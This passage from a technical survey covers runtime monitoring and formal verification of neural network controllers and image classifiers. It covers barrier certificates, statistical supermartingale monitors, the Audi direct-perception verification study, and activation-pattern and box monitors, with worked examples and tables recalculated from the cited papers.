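where v is the speed at which the follower closes the gap, T the time until the controller acts again, and B the braking rate. The first term is the distance lost while coasting, and the second is the distance lost while braking down to the speed of the car in front. Because v² appears, standard network verifiers can't handle the condition directly, as they accept only linear constraints. The paper therefore adds a procedure, Mosaic, that splits the problem into linear pieces and then checks any apparent counterexample exactly.

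On a benchmark for vertical aircraft collision avoidance, the tool proved networks safe for unlimited time in some scenarios. In the unsafe scenarios, it listed all the regions of states in which the network leaves the envelope. Engineers could use the list to retrain the network or build a fallback for those regions.

The proof makes it unnecessary to monitor the network's commands, but the physical model still needs monitoring. In the car example, the model assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, that the follower can always brake at rate B, and that the controller acts at least every T seconds. The first assumption is false on a real road. Suppose the follower drives at 30 metres per second behind a car doing 20, with B at 5 metres per second squared and T at 1 second. The condition permits coasting at any gap above 20 metres. But if the front car brakes at rate B just as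 the follower starts to coast, the follower travels 30 metres before braking and 90 while braking, and the front car travels 40, so the follower needs a gap of 80 metres.

At a gap of 25 metres, a model monitor would detect the front car's braking at the next measurement, too late to avoid a crash. It is better to include the braking in the model before proving anything, but the network must then keep four times the distance, and the fallback will take over more often in dense traffic.

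### Checking a learned certificate while the system runs

The invariant in VerSAILLE comes from people who understand the physics. For complicated systems, researchers often train a second network to supply the invariant as a barrier function, which assigns each state a number. The number must be zero or more for initial states and negative for unsafe states. Wherever it is zero, it must not be falling, so that the system cannot cross to the unsafe side. A trained network may violate these conditions, and checking them on all states takes a lot of computation. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) reports that an existing tool needed 50 seconds to check a barrier network with 2 layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds for one with 4 layers of 8, and gave no answer within two hours for one with 8 layers of 16.

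The monitor can instead check the certificate only at states the system could reach soon. At each control step, it takes the measured state and computes a region containing every state the system could reach within a fixed lookahead. This computation uses the equations of motion and the limits on the controller's commands, but not the controller itself, so the region is larger than the set of states the system would actually reach. If the region contains no unsafe state, the check is complete. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where the barrier value is zero. The barrier network uses ReLU, so it is linear on each of many small pieces of the state space, and the monitor can check a piece by solving linear inequalities. It checks the piece containing that point, then the neighbouring pieces inside the region. If any piece fails, the monitor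 triggers the fallback.

The paper proves that as long as the monitor accepts, the certificate conditions hold along the system's path for the whole lookahead. This requires that the region contains the path, that the piecewise check is correct, and that each computation finishes before the next measurement. Because the result is available only one step later, the region must extend two steps beyond the lookahead.

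In the experiment, a simulated satellite approaches another while staying within its line of sight. The state has six numbers, three for relative position and three for relative velocity, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. Henzinger and colleagues ran 323 traces from random starting states with lookaheads of 40 to 200 steps, or 4 to 20 seconds. The monitor raised no warnings on the two networks that the offline tool had verified. On a network with 16 layers of 16 neurons that the tool had found unsafe, it raised warnings on 5 traces at the shortest lookahead and 181 at the longest. It also raised warnings on the network whose offline verification had timed out, though the published counts there don't add up to 323 and are probably slightly wrong. The monitor finds fewer faults with a short lookahead because the region it checks rarely includes the part of the certificate that is wrong.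 Raising no warning in these cases is not necessarily an error, since the system may be safe for the next 4 seconds even with a bad certificate.

The average overhead stayed below 16 milliseconds per step, well within the 100 available. But the theorem holds only if every computation finishes in time, which an average doesn't establish. The paper acknowledges that the work increases near the boundary of the certified region, where a delay would do the most harm, and that a fallback may start too late if the system is already about to leave the region. The monitor also predicts the region from a linearised model of the orbit, so it would need something like a ModelPlex model monitor to detect that the model is wrong.

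### Statistical evidence against a certificate

When the environment is random, one unexpected measurement is weak evidence that a model is wrong. Two papers from October 2026 instead accumulate evidence over many steps. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a barrier function whose high values mean danger. The function is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and must be a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value never exceeds its current value. The probability of ever becoming unsafe is then at most the function's starting value, so a system with a starting value of 0.02 stays safe with a probability of at least 98%. The guarantee fails if training produced a bad barrier, or if conditions in operation differ from those in training.

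To test the certificate, the monitor keeps an evidence score M that starts at 1. After each step it multiplies M by 1 + λ·(change in barrier value), where λ is zero or more, fixed before the change is known, and small enough to keep M from becoming negative. If the certificate is valid, the expected change is zero or negative, so M cannot grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that M ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, because a higher probability would raise M's average above its starting value of 1. An alarm at M = 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% per run, however long the run lasts.

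*Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) proves the same kind of bound for a wider family of certificates, including certificates that a system will eventually reach a target. The monitor combines several rules for setting the stake, some of which give more weight to recent observations or to those from nearby states.

Both theorems limit the alarms raised while the certificate is valid. They do not limit missed alarms, which can occur only when the certificate is invalid. For example, a monitor that always sets λ to zero keeps M at 1 and never raises an alarm, so it satisfies both theorems but misses every violation. In the risk formula, a bound on false alarms limits unnecessary use of the fallback but not the miss rate.

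Cao and colleagues' robot experiment shows how the two errors trade off. A trained network controlled a robot arm in three household tasks while the researchers introduced faults, such as rotating its motion commands or pushing the hand with a constant force. A run was unsafe if the arm left a defined workspace. An alarm locked the arm's joints. They tried three alarm thresholds, all with α = 0.1. One is constant at 1/α. Early in the run, the "patient" threshold is much higher and the "impatient" one is lower, which weakens the impatient threshold's false-alarm bound. The table's bound for the impatient threshold is calculated from their formula.

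| Threshold | Bound on false alarms per run | Unsafe runs out of 180 |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 46.1% |
| Patient | 10% | 36.1% |
| Constant | 10% | 22.2% |
| Impatient | 27% | 10.6% |

The setting with the weakest false-alarm guarantee had the fewest unsafe runs, but the arm still left the workspace in 19 runs. In some of the runs the monitor missed, the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had accumulated enough evidence to raise an alarm. The paper states that the monitor is not meant to predict unsafe states, and that a system may move towards one without an alarm. On another benchmark with an invalid certificate, the monitor raised alarms in 47% of runs, although the system never became unsafe.

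Giacobbe and colleagues do bound missed alarms in one case, when a violation persists. They scale the evidence from each step so that its lowest possible value is −1, and assume that during the violation it averages at least ε and never exceeds 1. If the monitor includes a rule that always stakes ε/2, it raises an alarm within N steps with a probability of at least 1 − γ, provided that

N ≥ (8/ε²) · ln(1/(δργ))

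Here δ is the false-alarm limit and ρ is that rule's score when the violation begins. With δ and γ at 0.05 and ρ at 1, detecting a violation of ε = 0.1 requires about 4,800 steps, or 8 minutes at ten measurements a second. For ε = 0.01, it requires about 479,000 steps, or 13 hours.

Small violations were also hard to detect in the experiments. Weakening a standard feedback controller by 5% made the certificate condition fail at every step, by about 0.01 on average, but each of the three monitor variants raised an alarm in at most 19 of 50 runs. With a 20% loss, all three detected the violation in every run, but with median delays of 1,349 to 2,264 steps. In a simulated building with a heating fault, the condition failed only in some regions of the state space. The variant that favours nearby states detected the violation in all 50 runs, and the other two detected it in none.

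To use the detection bound in a safety argument, a designer would have to know the smallest violation that matters and show that the system can survive it for N steps. The bound does not cover violations that are smaller or that end before N steps.

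## A highway driving network verified over recorded activation ranges

The verified controllers of the previous section take a few physical quantities as inputs, such as a gap and a closing speed, so engineers can write conditions on them directly. A network that drives from a camera takes up to millions of pixel values, and nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a condition on pixels. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, faced this problem with a network from Audi. The network reads a camera image and outputs an orientation and the next waypoint, which is a point for the car to head for. It serves as a standby for a conventional system that first detects objects and lane markings.

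The goal was to prove properties such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the network never suggests steering strongly to the left". Such a network is too large for a solver to search in full. If every possible image is allowed as input, the solver also always finds a counterexample that experts reject as unrealistic, such as an image without any texture.

### Verifying only the last layers

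Cheng and colleagues cut the network at a late layer, layer 17 in their illustration. The layers up to the cut turn the image into a list of activations, and the remaining layers turn that list into a waypoint. The solver analyzes only the remaining layers, with the activations as input. This is sound because the image affects the output only through these activations. If no list of activations in a set S leads to a bad output, no image whose activations lie in S can either.

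A range-based tool could compute S by propagating the limits on pixel values through the early layers, which gives ranges that no image can exceed. The proof would then need no monitor, but these ranges are often too wide for the proof to succeed. Cheng and colleagues therefore ran the training images through the network and recorded the lowest and highest value of each neuron at the cut. In their example, one neuron takes values such as 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0.6, so its range is [−0.1, 0.6]. The solver must verify every combination of values inside the recorded ranges, including combinations that no training image produced.

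A new image can produce a value outside the recorded ranges, so the car has to check the values while it drives. If the neuron's value is 0.61, which is outside its range, the monitor raises a warning that the proof does not apply.

This is a form of assume-guarantee reasoning, which *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) describes for systems that contain neural networks. To show that a system has property P, engineers prove that one component satisfies P whenever an assumption holds, then show separately that the rest of the system meets the assumption. In the Audi case, the component is the last few layers and the assumption is that the activations lie in the recorded ranges. The monitor tests this assumption for each image, in place of a proof that the camera and the early layers always meet it.

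### Why the ranges were not enough

Cheng and colleagues found that minimum and maximum values were often too loose for a useful proof. To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the layer at the cut has two neurons, n₁ and n₂, both with the range [−0.1, 0.6], and the steering output is 10 × (n₁ − n₂). Negative values mean left, and −3 or lower means far left. The ranges allow n₁ = −0.1 together with n₂ = 0.6, which gives −7, so the proof fails.

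In the training data, however, the two neurons may rise and fall together, so that n₂ − n₁ always lies between −0.1 and 0.2. If the solver can assume this too, the output can't fall below −2 and the proof succeeds. The monitor then has to check the difference as well as the two ranges, and it rejects the pair (−0.1, 0.6) even though each value is within its recorded range. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues illustrate the same weakness in detectors that check each neuron separately.

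The Audi study recorded only the differences between neighbouring neurons in the layer. A layer of 1,000 neurons has 999 such differences but 499,500 pairs in total, and standard software computes the neighbouring differences in a single instruction. Recording only these can miss relationships, because the order of neurons in a layer is often arbitrary and two related neurons may be far apart. With five neurons and the limits above, the four differences allow n₅ to exceed n₁ by as much as 0.8. The ranges alone already limit that gap to 0.7, so the differences add no constraint between the two.

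### What holds for every accepted image

The monitor checks whether an image falls in exactly the set that the solver searched, so it has no missed alarms. Any image that passes satisfies the proved property, even one unlike the training data, such as a photograph of a kitchen. Box monitors of this kind may be poor at recognising unusual images, but this part of the guarantee does not depend on that ability.

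The proof does not depend on the early layers. The theorem would hold for all activations inside the recorded ranges even if a random number generator replaced those layers. It therefore applies to roads only as far as the early layers represent the road correctly.

For example, suppose the early layers turn an image of a left bend into activations typical of a right bend. The last layers then steer right, as the theorem allows, and the car leaves the road. If an image of a right bend instead produces activations typical of a left bend, the last layers may steer far left. The theorem does not forbid this, because the activations don't indicate a right bend. In both cases every neuron can be inside its recorded range, and the monitor then accepts the image.

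### The learned definition of a right bend

The property applies only to right bends, so the solver needs a condition on the activations that represents "the road bends right". Cheng and colleagues obtained one by training a second, small network called an input property characterizer. People label each training image as a right bend or not, and the characterizer learns to predict the labels from the activations at the cut. The solver then searches for a list of activations that is within the recorded limits, is classified as a right bend by the characterizer, and makes the last layers steer far left. The proof succeeds if no such list exists.

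The solver has proved that the last layers never steer far left when the classifier outputs "right bend". To extend this result to roads that actually bend right, Cheng and colleagues assume "perfect generalization". They train the classifier until it is correct on all training images, then assume it is correct on every possible input. No learned classifier can be expected to meet that assumption, and their paper goes on to consider what remains of the guarantee without it.

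They sort images into four outcomes and give each outcome a probability. The counts below are invented and cover 10,000 images that the monitor accepted, 900 of which show a right bend.

| | Road bends right | Road does not bend right |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier detects a right bend | α: 800 | β: 200 |
| Classifier detects no right bend | γ: 100 | 1 − α − β − γ: 8,900 |

The proof covers the 1,000 images in the first row, so the network does not steer far left on any of them. The 8,900 images show roads that do not bend right, so they can't violate the property, which applies only to right bends. The remaining 100 images are right bends that the classifier missed, and the network could steer far left on all of them. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the correctness claim holds only with probability 1 − γ, which is 99% here.

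This follows because a violation requires a right bend that the classifier missed, so violations can't be more frequent than such misses. It holds for one image drawn at random from the same mix of images used to determine γ, and only if γ is the true frequency and not an estimate.

Their claim also requires that "all data points used in training" the classifier are safe. More precisely, if the classifier missed a right bend in a training image, the network must not steer far left on that image. The derivation above does not use this condition. If the classifier is right on every training image, the condition applies to none of them. When it makes mistakes, it is sensible to rule out known counterexamples this way, but doing so doesn't guarantee that the network is safe on the next missed bend. If 50 missed bends were a random sample from the road and the network handled all of them safely,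 we could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 6% of missed bends. Training images can't support this inference, because the classifier, and possibly the driving network, learned from them.

### How much 1 − γ is worth

γ is a share of all images and not of right bends. In the example, the classifier misses 100 of 900 right bends, or 11%, and the proof covers the other 89%. The 99% looks much better because most images don't show a right bend at all. The next table applies the formula to other classifiers.

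| Classifier | α | γ | 1 − γ | Right bends the proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 8% | 1% | 99% | 89% |
| As above, on a road with a tenth as many right bends | 0.8% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 89% |
| Fair coin | 4.5% | 4.5% | 95.5% | 50% |
| Always outputs "no right bend" | 0% | 9% | 91% | 0% |

With the last classifier, the proof succeeds immediately because no activations satisfy its condition, yet the formula still gives 91%. The share of right bends that the proof covers, α/(α + γ), is less misleading and should be reported along with 1 − γ.

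False detections (β) do not weaken the bound, but they make the proof harder because the solver has to check more lists of activations. The proof also rules out far-left steering on the 200 images that the classifier wrongly labels as right bends. If some of them show a sharp left bend, the theorem guarantees that the network won't steer far left when it should.

Estimating γ also requires new labelled images, because γ is zero by construction on the training images. Showing with 95% confidence that γ is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 independent images with no missed bends. Five minutes of driving at ten frames a second yields 3,000 images, but they are too similar to count as independent. Cheng and colleagues report no values for α, β or γ. Their data came from one segment of the German A9 motorway, in varying weather and lanes.

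Poor detection of unusual images can raise γ. Suppose snow is rare in the data and the classifier misses 60% of right bends in snow. If the activations stay within the recorded limits, the monitor accepts these images, and during a snowfall γ rises from 1% to 5.4% (60% of the 9% of images that show right bends). The theorem about activations still holds. The classifier is part of the property, not the monitor, so it need not run in the car. Running it wouldn't help, because it would output "no right bend" for every bend it missed.

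The recorded activation ranges give an exact guarantee about the network's last layers, but the connection between that guarantee and actual driving is an estimate that holds only in conditions like those where it was measured.

### What the study proved and failed to prove

Cheng and colleagues proved, conditionally, that the Audi network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead in that case, and they suspect a limitation of the network itself. There may also be a simpler reason. The correct waypoint in a gentle right bend is almost straight ahead, so proving that "bends right" and "steers straight" exclude each other requires sharp boundaries for both.

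A failed proof does not show that the car would go straight on in a bend, because the solver searches combinations of activations, and a combination that breaks the property may not correspond to any real image. Tighter limits might exclude that combination, but they would also make the monitor reject more images. The study does not report how often the monitor rejected images, so we don't know how often the network could be used under this check.

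Some properties could not be verified because the classifier could not learn the condition. When Cheng and colleagues trained one to detect traffic in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They explain this with the information bottleneck theory, according to which a network that reduces an image to a few numbers discards information it does not need to compute them. If the waypoint does not depend on traffic in the next lane, the late layers need not represent that traffic.

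A rule such as "never steer left when a car is on the left" can't be stated at that cut, which limits the method where it would be most useful. Cutting earlier would probably preserve more information about traffic, but the solver would have more layers to analyse. If the activations at the cut contain no information about neighbouring cars, as the classifier's near-chance accuracy suggests, the network's output can't respond to those cars. Cheng and colleagues expect that more data or deliberately altered images would produce a counterexample.

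### Widening the ranges after an alarm

The 2019 method ends with a warning when a value leaves its range. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, asked what engineers should do next. They used a one-tenth scale model car that follows a lane with a camera. Its network outputs a number between 0 and 1 that sets the horizontal position of the waypoint in the image. They cut the network after its convolutional layers, which extract visual features, and recorded each neuron's range at that point, adding some margin. They then drove the car around the track. Whenever an image produced a neuron value outside its range, they widened the range to include that value and repeated the proof.

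Repeating the proof takes little computation because the old proof already established a range for every later layer. If the widened input range still produces values within the old range after two layers, the rest of the old proof applies unchanged. In the paper's worked example, two inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the old proof bounds a neuron two layers on by 12. When the upper limit on both inputs rises to 1.1, simple range arithmetic gives a bound of 12.4, which exceeds 12. But that arithmetic adds the maxima of two earlier neurons, which can't both occur at once. An exact solver finds the true maximum is 6.2, so the rest of the old proof still applies.

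In four test cases, repeating the proof for the wider ranges took 0.16% to 5.27% of the original time. When they also adjusted the weights of the later layers slightly, the new proof took 4% to 9% of the original time in three cases and 38% in the fourth. They kept the convolutional layers fixed throughout. Retraining those layers would have changed the activations for the same image, so they would have had to record the ranges again.

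This procedure preserves the output guarantee and reduces false alarms, but each widening also makes the monitor accept more inputs. If the value that triggered the alarm came from an image taken through a dirty lens, the monitor accepts such images from then on. The solver can confirm that the output for those images stays within its limits, but not that the waypoint is in the right place. Somebody has to look at the image and decide whether the car should be driving in those conditions.

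### What later work has added

Verification tools can now split much larger networks. In *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, Duong and colleagues (2025) also cut a network into parts and use a range at each cut as the assumption for the next part. They start from sampled values too, but then prove the range instead of monitoring it at runtime. In their example, a neuron has a proved but loose range of −5 to 5, while samples stay between −2 and 2. The tool tries to prove a range of −3 to 3. If that fails, the attempt still yields a valid range of −4 to 4, which is tight enough for the rest of the proof.

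Their tool solved 95 of 140 test problems, while the best conventional verifier solved 14. The tool solved 13 of the 20 problems for the largest network, which had 110 layers and about a million neurons. All the problems are local robustness properties, so each proof covers only images almost identical to a given one. The work removes the need for a monitor at the cut, but it does not describe a situation such as a right bend.

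Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, generalise the classifier to "specification networks", which stand in for conditions that nobody can write as formulas. Their example is "if the specification network detects a stop sign, the driving network must brake". They advise training the specification network on different data from the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, to avoid systematic errors. The bend classifier in the Audi study could not be independent of the driving network, because it reads that network's activations. A separate network that reads the pixels avoids the shared early layers, but the solver then has to analyse both networks from the image onwards. Xie and colleagues tested their method on traffic signs and handwritten digits, not on road scenes.

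*Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models* (Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues, 2024) avoids labelling images for each condition. It uses CLIP, a model trained on images with captions, and fits a linear map with an offset from the late activations of an image classifier to CLIP's representation. A condition such as "wheels are more strongly present than ears" then becomes a comparison between the mapped activations and the text for each concept. This makes conditions much easier to write, but a proved property holds only relative to the learned map. Mangal and colleagues check only statistically whether the map matches human judgement, so the gap that γ measures in the Audi study remains.

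Theorem provers can also combine a proof about a network with a proof about the machine it controls. Daggitt and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice*, report what they believe is the first such result in a general-purpose prover. For a camera network, the proof would also need a statement about how images relate to the vehicle's position, and the Audi study has only a learned classifier in place of that statement.

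## Image classifiers monitored by activation patterns

The proof in the Audi study assumed that activations stayed within the recorded ranges. Other researchers record activations only to warn when a classifier receives an image unlike its training images. A classifier gives every image one label from a fixed list, so if the list has no "none of these" entry, a traffic sign classifier will label even an advertising poster as some traffic sign.

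### Recording which neurons are on

In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka built such a monitor for networks with ReLU neurons, which output either zero ("off") or a positive number ("on"). They chose a layer close to the output, because late layers tend to represent high-level features. A pattern is the list of on and off states in that layer, written as ones and zeros. They build the monitor after training, in four steps:

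1. Run every training image through the network and set aside the ones it gets wrong.
2. Write down the pattern that each remaining image produces.
3. Keep a separate store of patterns for each label.
4. Add to each store every pattern that differs from a recorded one in at most γ positions. (The number of differing positions is the Hamming distance.)

At runtime, the network outputs a label and the monitor checks whether the current activation pattern is stored for that label. If it isn't, the monitor raises a warning.

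For example, suppose the layer has four neurons and three training images of stop signs produced the patterns 1010, 1000 and 1110. With γ = 0, the monitor accepts only these three of the 16 possible patterns. It rejects 1100, although this differs from 1110 in a single neuron. With γ = 1, it also accepts every pattern that differs from one of the three in a single neuron, which brings the total to ten, including 1100. With γ = 2, it accepts 15 patterns, and only 0101 still triggers a warning. The designer has to choose γ with care, since in this example raising it from 1 to 2 makes the monitor almost useless.

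Real layers are much larger. A layer of 40 neurons has about 1.1 trillion possible patterns, and γ = 2 can add 820 neighbours for each recorded one. The study therefore stores the patterns in binary decision diagrams, which Boniol and colleagues also used to compress the ACAS Xu tables. For the three stop-sign patterns, a lookup starts with the first neuron and rejects the image if that neuron is off. If the second neuron is on, the third must be on too, but if the second is off, the third can be either. The fourth must be off in both cases. A lookup takes at most one test per neuron, however many patterns are stored.

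The diagrams become impractical above roughly 200 neurons. For larger layers, the method monitors only the neurons that most influence the label's score. In their 2023 tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe a later variant that drops the diagrams, keeps all patterns in GPU memory and counts the differing positions in parallel.

### How many errors the pattern monitor caught

The first test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The network misclassified 119 of the 10,000 test images (1.19%). The study reports the share of images that the monitor rejected and the share of rejected images that the network misclassified. The counts and the last column are calculated from these figures.

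| γ | Images rejected | Rejected images the network got wrong | Share of all 119 errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 766 (7.66%) | 82 (10.70%) | 69% |
| 1 | 201 (2.01%) | 44 (21.89%) | 37% |
| 2 | 60 (0.6%) | 19 (31.66%) | 16% |

The study emphasises the last row, where the monitor gives no warning for 99.4% of images and nearly a third of its warnings coincide with an error. But this monitor accepts 100 of the 119 misclassified images. As γ increases, a larger share of warnings coincide with errors, but the monitor catches fewer errors overall.

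The second test used the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), which has 43 kinds of sign. The researchers built a monitor only for the stop sign and watched 21 of the 84 neurons in the layer. With γ = 0, the monitor rejected 32.92% of the images, and the network was wrong on 10.13% of those. With γ = 3, it rejected 4.58%, and the network was wrong on 54.54% of those. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 240 images, which would make the last figure 6 errors among 11 rejected images. With so few images, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

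Both tests used ordinary digits and signs, so they don't show how well the monitor detects images of something else.

### Boxes around activation values

On-off patterns ignore how strongly a neuron responds. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, instead record the range of each neuron's values, as the Audi study did, but separately for each label. They group a label's training images into clusters with similar activations, and the ranges for each cluster form a box. The monitor accepts an image if its activations lie in any box for the predicted label.

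In their example with two neurons, the images of one class produce the values (0.3, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.4, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48), so the box runs from 0.3 to 0.52 for the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 for the second. An image of the other class produces (0.02, 0.33), which is far outside the box. An on-off monitor cannot distinguish this image from the other four, because both neurons are on for all five.

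To test detection of unseen classes, the researchers trained each network on only some of the classes in a dataset and then tested it on all of them. A network always mislabels an image from a class it has no label for, so any such image that the monitor accepts is a miss. They used MNIST, GTSRB, the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They report detection rates as bar charts and describe the main trends in the text:

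- Rejecting an image when any of several layers is outside its boxes mainly added correct warnings. This helped most when the network knew few classes.
- On MNIST with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging every box by 9% removed all false alarms. Larger boxes also accept more unknown digits.
- GTSRB has fewer than 1,000 training images per class, too few to fill out the boxes. The researchers had to use coarser clusters there and enlarge the boxes by 10%.
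- A tighter shape that also limits sums and differences of neuron values did worse on MNIST in one layer than plain boxes in four layers, and took 121 seconds instead of 2.

The monitor took less than a millisecond per image. The pattern monitor with decision diagrams ran out of memory (8 gigabytes) on a layer of 84 neurons.

### Measuring the empty space in a box

A box can contain large regions where no training image fell, and the monitor accepts any input that lands there. Wu, Falcone and Bensalem (2021) measure this in *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* by drawing one box around all the points of a label and dividing each side into as many equal parts as there are points. They then count the cells that the smaller cluster boxes touch.

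Their example has five points for two neurons. In three of them, the first neuron is low (0.1 to 0.2) and the second is high (0.5 to 1.0). In the other two, the first is high (0.6 to 1.0) and the second is low (0.2 to 0.3). A single box around all five points has 5 × 5 = 25 cells. A box around the group of three touches 4 cells and a box around the pair touches 3. Together they cover 7 of the 25 cells, or 28%, while a monitor with the single large box would also accept the other 72%. Designers can use this figure to decide how finely to cluster before they run any test images.

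Wu and colleagues also record the activations of training images that the network got wrong and build boxes for them. The monitor accepts an image if its activations fall only in the boxes for correct answers. If they fall in both kinds of box, the monitor reports "uncertain", and it rejects everything else. The boxes for wrong answers are built from few examples. The MNIST network was 99.76% accurate in training, which leaves about 144 mistakes among 60,000 images, or about 14 per digit.

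Wu and colleagues built 480 monitors, one for each combination of ten digits, four layers and twelve clustering settings, and tested them on 10,000 digits (MNIST) and 10,000 clothing pictures (Fashion-MNIST). At the output layer, the monitors had very few false alarms but very many misses, which they attribute to boxes that are too coarse. Finer clusters reduced the misses considerably for some digits but made little difference for 3, 5, 6 and 9. The best layer to watch was the output layer on MNIST and usually an earlier one on Fashion-MNIST, and they know of no rule that predicts which layer is best.

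### What "sound" means for these monitors

These papers borrow the idea of a sound approximation from program analysis, where an analysis is sound if it covers everything a program can do. Their approximation covers only what the network did on the recorded images. The monitor stores every recorded pattern, so it never rejects a recorded image. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* presents this as a "sure guarantee" that should make certification easier than a statistical claim would.

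The guarantee does not extend to new images. With γ = 0, the MNIST monitor rejected 684 test digits that the network classified correctly. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many misclassified images the monitor accepts, since a monitor that accepts every image would also satisfy it.

Henzinger and colleagues prove a stronger statement for boxes that have "converged", meaning that no further image of a known class would enlarge them. With such boxes, the monitor never rejects a correct prediction. But nobody can confirm convergence from a finite set of images. To simulate it, the researchers added the test images of the known classes to the data used to build the boxes. This necessarily removed all false alarms on those images, but it often barely reduced the detection of unknown classes.

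None of these monitors has a verified domain, because nobody has proved anything about the network's output on the stored patterns. An accepted image resembles the training images in some of its activations, but this does not guarantee that its label is right.

### Turning a pattern into the condition of a proof

A theorem can also assume that an input produces a particular activation pattern. A ReLU network is hard to analyse because each neuron can be on or off. Once a pattern fixes these states, the neurons compute plain weighted sums.

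Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019), in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has inputs x₁ and x₂, two layers of two neurons, and scores y₁ and y₂ for two classes:

- First layer: a = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- Second layer: c = max(0, 0.5a − 0.2b) and d = max(0, −0.5a + 0.1b)
- Scores: y₁ = c − d and y₂ = d − c

In the pattern "a on, b off", b is zero, so c equals 0.5a, which is positive, and d is zero. Then y₁ = 0.5a and y₂ = −0.5a, so the network chooses class 1. This holds for all the infinitely many inputs with this pattern, which are the points where x₁ > x₂ and x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0. At runtime, a monitor only has to check neurons a and b to establish that the theorem applies, and it accepts exactly the inputs the theorem covers.

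Patterns that fix the activation state of every neuron up to some layer often match only one image and a few near copies. The researchers therefore prefer patterns in a single late layer, which cover many of these small groups of images. A decision tree learns candidate patterns from recorded activations, and a solver tries to prove them. If the solver finds a counterexample, the researchers add conditions on more neurons and try again.

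On one of the ACAS Xu networks, a pattern for "clear of conflict" matched 109,417 of 384,221 recorded inputs, or 28%. The solver could prove the pattern only after two rounds of strengthening, and a version used in a later proof fixed 48 of the layer's 50 neurons. The 28% was measured for the learned pattern, so it may not hold for the proved one.

Gopinath and colleagues also suggest using patterns to save computation. The system runs the network up to the monitored layer and, if a pattern matches, outputs that pattern's label without running the remaining layers. If the pattern has been proved, this label is always the same as the full network's, even when the full network is wrong.

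### How much of the test data a proved pattern covers

For images, the alternative to using activation patterns is to prove that the label stays the same in a small neighbourhood of each training image. Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) found in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications* that such neighbourhoods cover none of the MNIST test images. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) also describes this kind of condition as too restrictive for unseen data.

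Geng and colleagues look for one pattern per digit that spans all the layers. For each neuron, they count how often it is on across the training images of that digit. With δ = 0.99, the pattern requires a neuron to be on if it was on for at least 99% of the images and off if it was on for at most 1%, and ignores it otherwise. Lowering δ adds more neurons to the pattern, so fewer images match. The table adds up their counts for the ten digits of the MNIST test set.

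| δ | Test images that match their own digit's pattern | Matches with another digit's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 9,749 (97.5%) | 208 |
| 0.99 | 7,815 (78.2%) | 24 |
| 0.95 | 2,924 (29.2%) | 1 |
| 0.90 | 778 (7.8%) | 0 |

At δ = 0.99, the solver proved that every input that follows the pattern for the digit 1 gets the label 1. This pattern covers 959 of the 1,135 test images of a 1, or 84%. The paper's abstract gives this 84% figure for MNIST as a whole, but the patterns for the other digits cover 71% to 82% of their test images, and the paper reports a proof over the whole input space only for the digit 1.

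The guarantee cannot be proved for all ten digits at δ = 1.00, although the 97.5% coverage there would be much better for availability. For every pair of patterns, Geng and colleagues could construct an input that follows both. The network gives that input only one label, so at least one of the two patterns does not guarantee its digit. At most one of the ten theorems could therefore be true. At δ = 0.99, they proved that no input follows two patterns.

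The method was much weaker on CIFAR-10. No pattern existed at δ = 1.00, and the study combined stricter patterns with neighbourhoods around individual photographs. For the largest neighbourhoods and δ = 0.90, the solver succeeded for 3 of 7 photographs, ruling out only one wrong label for each.

A proof of this kind shows that the network outputs 1, not that the image contains a 1. If an image of another digit follows the pattern, the theorem guarantees that the network will mislabel it. The paper prints a test image with the label 7 that follows the verified pattern for 1, although its counts list no such image at δ = 0.99.

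*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that learns such rules, sends them to a solver and can check them at runtime. Its rules may use thresholds on activations as well as on-off states. On MNIST, a rule for the digit 5 matched 78% of the test images of a 5, and the solver proved it in 15 seconds. The proof was probably easy because the rule applies to the network's last layer, which has one neuron for each of the ten digits. The rule requires the value for 5 to exceed 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit on each of the others. Eight of those nine limits are below 2,202.6, which rules out their digits immediately and leaves only 9, whose limit is 2,664, for the solver to exclude. A rule for the digit 2 in the layer before covered 18% of the test images, and after 20 minutes the solver had excluded six of the nine other labels.

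The proof for the digit 5 also assumes that every pixel, and every neuron in the layer, stays within the range seen in the matching training images. A monitor that tests only the rule can therefore accept inputs that the proof does not cover. To avoid this, it would also have to check the pixel and neuron ranges, which could lower the 78%.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

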